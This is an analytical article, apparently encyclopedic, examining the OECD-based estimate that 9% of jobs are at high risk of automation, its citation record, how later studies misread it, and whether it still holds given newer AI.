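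A further objection was that firms can simplify work to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. This is a good reason not to treat 9% as an upper limit, since PIAAC records how firms organise work today. But work can also become harder to automate. In the US and Germany, which ran the survey twice, Falck and colleagues found that scores fell most in the occupations that had scored highest in 2012. Workers there may have taken on tasks that are harder to automate, or those with the most automatable jobs may have left. Errors in the first survey could also explain part of the pattern, because unusually high scores tend to be lower the next time.

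Osborne and Frey proposed judging the models by how well they predict expert labels that were not used to fit them. They reported that their own classifier was substantially more accurate on this test than Nedelkoska and Quintini's linear model. They argued that this accuracy supports the classifier's many scores close to 0 or 1.

Their measure of accuracy, the AUC, cannot support that conclusion. It is the probability that a randomly chosen occupation labelled "automatable" scores higher than a randomly chosen one without that label, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Lowering every 0.95 to 0.65 and raising every 0.05 to 0.35 would leave the AUC unchanged and reduce the high-risk share to zero. The labels also cannot test whether differences between workers matter, because each occupation has only one label, and a model that correctly distinguished between two cashiers would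 not get a higher AUC.

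## How the article has been cited and whether 9% still holds

On 22 October 2025, the EconPapers page for "Revisiting the Risk of Automation" listed 209 citations. By 21 November 2026, co-author Ulrich Theodor Zierahn-Weilage's profile on CitEc, an economics citation index, showed 235 for the article. Both sites belong to RePEc, a shared catalogue of economics research, so most of the 26 extra citations are probably new rather than the result of different counting methods.

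The same profile shows 431 citations for the 2016 OECD paper. A CitEc ranking made when the paper had 417 citations put it second among the 326 working papers in its OECD series. The OECD paper came out before the article and covers more countries, and the article requires a subscription. Both contain the 9% figure, so a writer can cite either for it. Adding the two totals would double-count papers that cite both.

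Other indexes give different totals. Rankless' profile *Melanie Arntz*, based on the open database OpenAlex, lists about 2,500 citations for all of Arntz's work but only 967 "indexed" ones. According to the site, such databases have incomplete records, cover different journals and update late. They may also treat versions of a paper differently, and an index that counts every version will get a higher total than one that merges them. RePEc's list of works citing Arntz and colleagues' OECD paper shows one 2022 study by Cecily Josten and Grace Lordan four times, once as a journal article and three times as a working paper.

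### How recent papers use the figure

In *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions*, a study of job postings in Egypt, Dawoud, Samir and colleagues (2025) use the 9% as a low benchmark beside Frey and Osborne's 47%. They attribute the lower figure to analyzing the tasks within occupations. The 9% is correct as an OECD average, but the 47% is for the United States. The article's own comparison of 38% with 9% would have suited their point better because both figures are for the United States.

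Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, credit Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn with a range of "9–14% across OECD countries". No country in the OECD paper is above 12%, so the 14% probably comes from Nedelkoska and Quintini's later study. The range joins the averages of two different groups of countries, but readers could mistake it for a margin of error around a single estimate.

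In *From Occupations to Tasks*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) come close to treating the 9% as a forecast. They begin by calling the fear of large-scale unemployment "not unfounded", then cite the 47% and the "less alarming rate of 9%". They also write that the research behind the 9% kept its focus on occupations, when in fact it shifted away from them.

Some of the confusion began with Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn. In a 2018 essay with Arnold and others, they wrote that the high estimates "vastly overestimate the number of jobs that will actually become redundant". But neither the high estimates nor the 9% measures redundancies, as they go on to explain.

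### Why 9% at high risk does not mean 9% of jobs lost

Arnold and colleagues, including Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, argue that firms adopt technology slowly, that workers can change tasks, and that new technology also creates jobs.

On adoption, they cite a survey of German companies from early 2016. About half used technologies classed in the survey as part of the fourth industrial revolution, such as networked production or software for analysing large amounts of data. But production equipment of this kind made up only 5% of the average firm's assets, and such office and communications equipment only 8%. Firms faced high investment costs, had to train staff, and worried about data protection and cyber security. Most such obstacles only delay automation, but Arnold and colleagues thought a preference for human contact, for example in care, might limit it even in the long run.

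The 2016 survey is a poor guide to the spread of current AI, because a firm can subscribe to software without rebuilding a factory. Gupta and Kumar cite a McKinsey finding that by mid-2025, 62% of enterprises were experimenting with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on their own. But experimenting with the technology is very different from reorganising work around it, and the German figures show how large that gap can be.

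Workers may also keep their jobs by moving to tasks that the technology makes more productive. In a German survey, only a third of the employees who thought a machine could take over their job worried about losing it, and Arnold and colleagues suggest that such adjustment may be why. But those employees may have been too optimistic.

Gupta and Kumar think that AI agents make such adjustment less likely. Suppose an agent can close a company's monthly books at 80% of a bookkeeper's quality, and one person can correct the remaining errors of fifty agents. The company would then do better to abolish the role and keep a small team for exceptions than to find new work for its bookkeepers. The example is hypothetical, but it is a serious challenge to the article's reasoning. If they are right, a few hard-to-automate tasks may no longer save a job.

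Arnold and colleagues base their discussion of job creation on a study of Europe between 1999 and 2010 by Gregory, Zierahn and Anna Salomons. Technological change replaced some workers but raised the demand for labour overall. Goods became cheaper, so people bought more of them, and they spent part of their higher incomes on local services. The gain was considerably larger if the owners of capital also spent their profits in Europe. This is good evidence that job creation can outweigh job losses, but the study period ended before the technology now in question existed.

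### Later research on differences within occupations

Researchers widely adopted the idea of rating tasks instead of whole occupations, but were slower to take up the article's more distinctive idea that people in the same occupation do different tasks. Gupta and Kumar, for example, call occupation-level labels "too coarse", but they take their tasks from O\*NET, so every credit analyst in a region gets the same score.

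Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, gave each worker a score for exposure to AI. They started from an index that rates US occupations by how closely the abilities each occupation requires match what AI can do. They used US workers' answers in PIAAC to estimate how these abilities relate to 18 survey questions, such as how often someone gives presentations, fills in forms or writes computer code. They then applied the results to workers in 53 countries.

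When they gave an occupation the same score everywhere, average exposure in the least developed countries was about 0.5 US standard deviations below the US average. With workers' own tasks, the gap grew to 0.8. Different tasks within occupations accounted for 78% of the variance between countries and different mixes of occupations for 31%, while the interaction between the two subtracted 9%. (The introduction gives 22% for occupations, which matches 31% minus 9%.)

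The 78% refers to differences between country averages, such as between the work of clerks in a poor country and in a rich one. It doesn't measure how much two clerks in the same office differ. Like the article's model, the method starts from ratings of whole occupations. In the US, the new scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the original index across two-digit occupations, but this confirms only the ranking of occupations.

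Lewandowski and colleagues also compared two rounds of PIAAC in 13 high-income countries. Average exposure rose in all of them except Hungary, mainly because the tasks within occupations changed. Spitz-Oener had found a similar pattern in West Germany when computers spread.

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, studied what happens to pay within an occupation when a machine takes over one of its tasks. In their model, each occupation combines several tasks, and workers are better at some than at others. They estimated these skills from a long-running US survey of people's wages and occupations, then simulated fully automating the task of processing and analysing records.

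Average pay rose in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerk, but people already working in them lost pay on average. Clerks who were especially good with records lost their advantage, left for other occupations and earned less. Those who were better at serving customers or coordinating work tended to stay, spent more time on those tasks and earned more. The largest gains went to people who became clerks because they no longer needed to be good with records.

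These results are simulated, and workers in the model change occupation too easily. Only 18% stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the survey. Freund and Mann acknowledge that this may overstate the gains of people who move in, but they cite earlier research on industrial robots in Germany that found a similar pattern. Workers who stayed at their firms tended to gain, while those who left tended to lose.

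In their model, everyone in an occupation does the same mix of tasks and only their skills differ, so the model does not test the article's measurements. But it supports a broader version of the article's argument, that an occupation's score is a poor predictor of what will happen to the individuals in it.

### Whether 9% describes the present

The 9% is an estimate for the early 2010s. US workers described their tasks for PIAAC in 2011 and 2012, and the scores are ultimately based on what Frey and Osborne's experts thought machines could do in 2013.

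As a result, programming, writing articles and reading books lower a job's estimated risk in the model, while work with the fingers or hands raises it. Gupta and Kumar's ratings of current AI suggest the opposite. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rate AI at 0.95 for understanding written text and 0.93 for writing, but only 0.10 for manual dexterity. The dexterity score is low partly because they focus on software rather than robots. The high scores are based partly on exam results from GPT-4, which was released in 2023, so if anything they understate what AI can now do with text. Gupta and Kumar also report that AI agents had begun to complete multi-step programming tasks.

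Correcting the three coefficients for programming, writing articles and reading books would not change the estimate much. Together, these tasks take up only about 1% of the average worker's time. If they no longer lowered the score and the rest of the model stayed the same, the score of a job with average amounts of each would rise by little more than one percentage point.

Education lowers the model's scores more than any single task does. In contrast, Lewandowski and colleagues found that exposure to AI rises with education. Within the same two-digit occupation, workers with tertiary education had exposure scores 0.40 standard deviations higher than those with only primary education, even after allowing for literacy. Exposure is not the same as automatability, because AI may help exposed workers instead of replacing them. But the finding undermines the assumption that educated workers are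 safe because machines cannot do their kind of work.

The share of jobs that machines could technically do is probably higher now than when Arntz and colleagues made their estimate, because machines have kept the abilities they had in 2013 and gained many more, especially in work with text. Calculating the new share would take new expert judgements and recent data on what workers do, so adjusting the old model would not be enough.

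Newer estimates do not fill the gap, because they measure other things:

- Xu and colleagues put 25.1% of O\*NET occupations at substantial risk. They count occupations, not jobs, so an occupation with a thousand workers counts as much as one with a million.
- Dawoud and colleagues put 20.9% of jobs at high risk, but their sample consists of online job postings in Egypt, and their threshold is 60% instead of 70%.
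- Gupta and Kumar project that 93.2% of 236 mostly white-collar US occupations will reach at least moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030. Even the occupations they single out, such as credit analysts and judges, score only 0.43 to 0.47, well below their high-risk threshold of 0.65. The results also depend on the speed of adoption they assume.

Employment figures cannot easily show whether the 9% was right. The estimate leaves out whether firms adopt the technology, so a high-scoring job could still exist in 2026 even if the estimate was right, and firms also cut jobs for reasons other than automation. A better test would be whether workers with high scores were more likely to lose their jobs than others in the same occupation. That would require following the same people over time, but the two main rounds of PIAAC interviewed different people.

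Newer data also show that tasks differ within occupations, a finding that does not depend on the 9% estimate. Dawoud and colleagues used an AI model to break each job posting into tasks and judge which ones generative AI could do. Among postings for financial associates, an occupational group with an average risk of 62.5%, 76 scored at least 60%, but 25 scored 40% or less.

It is less certain that these differences still keep jobs below the high-risk threshold. In the earlier example, three workers' jobs would have scored 75%, but each fell below 70% because one worker gave presentations, one programmed and one wrote articles. If programming and writing no longer lower a job's score, two of those jobs return to 75% and only the one with presentations stays below the threshold.
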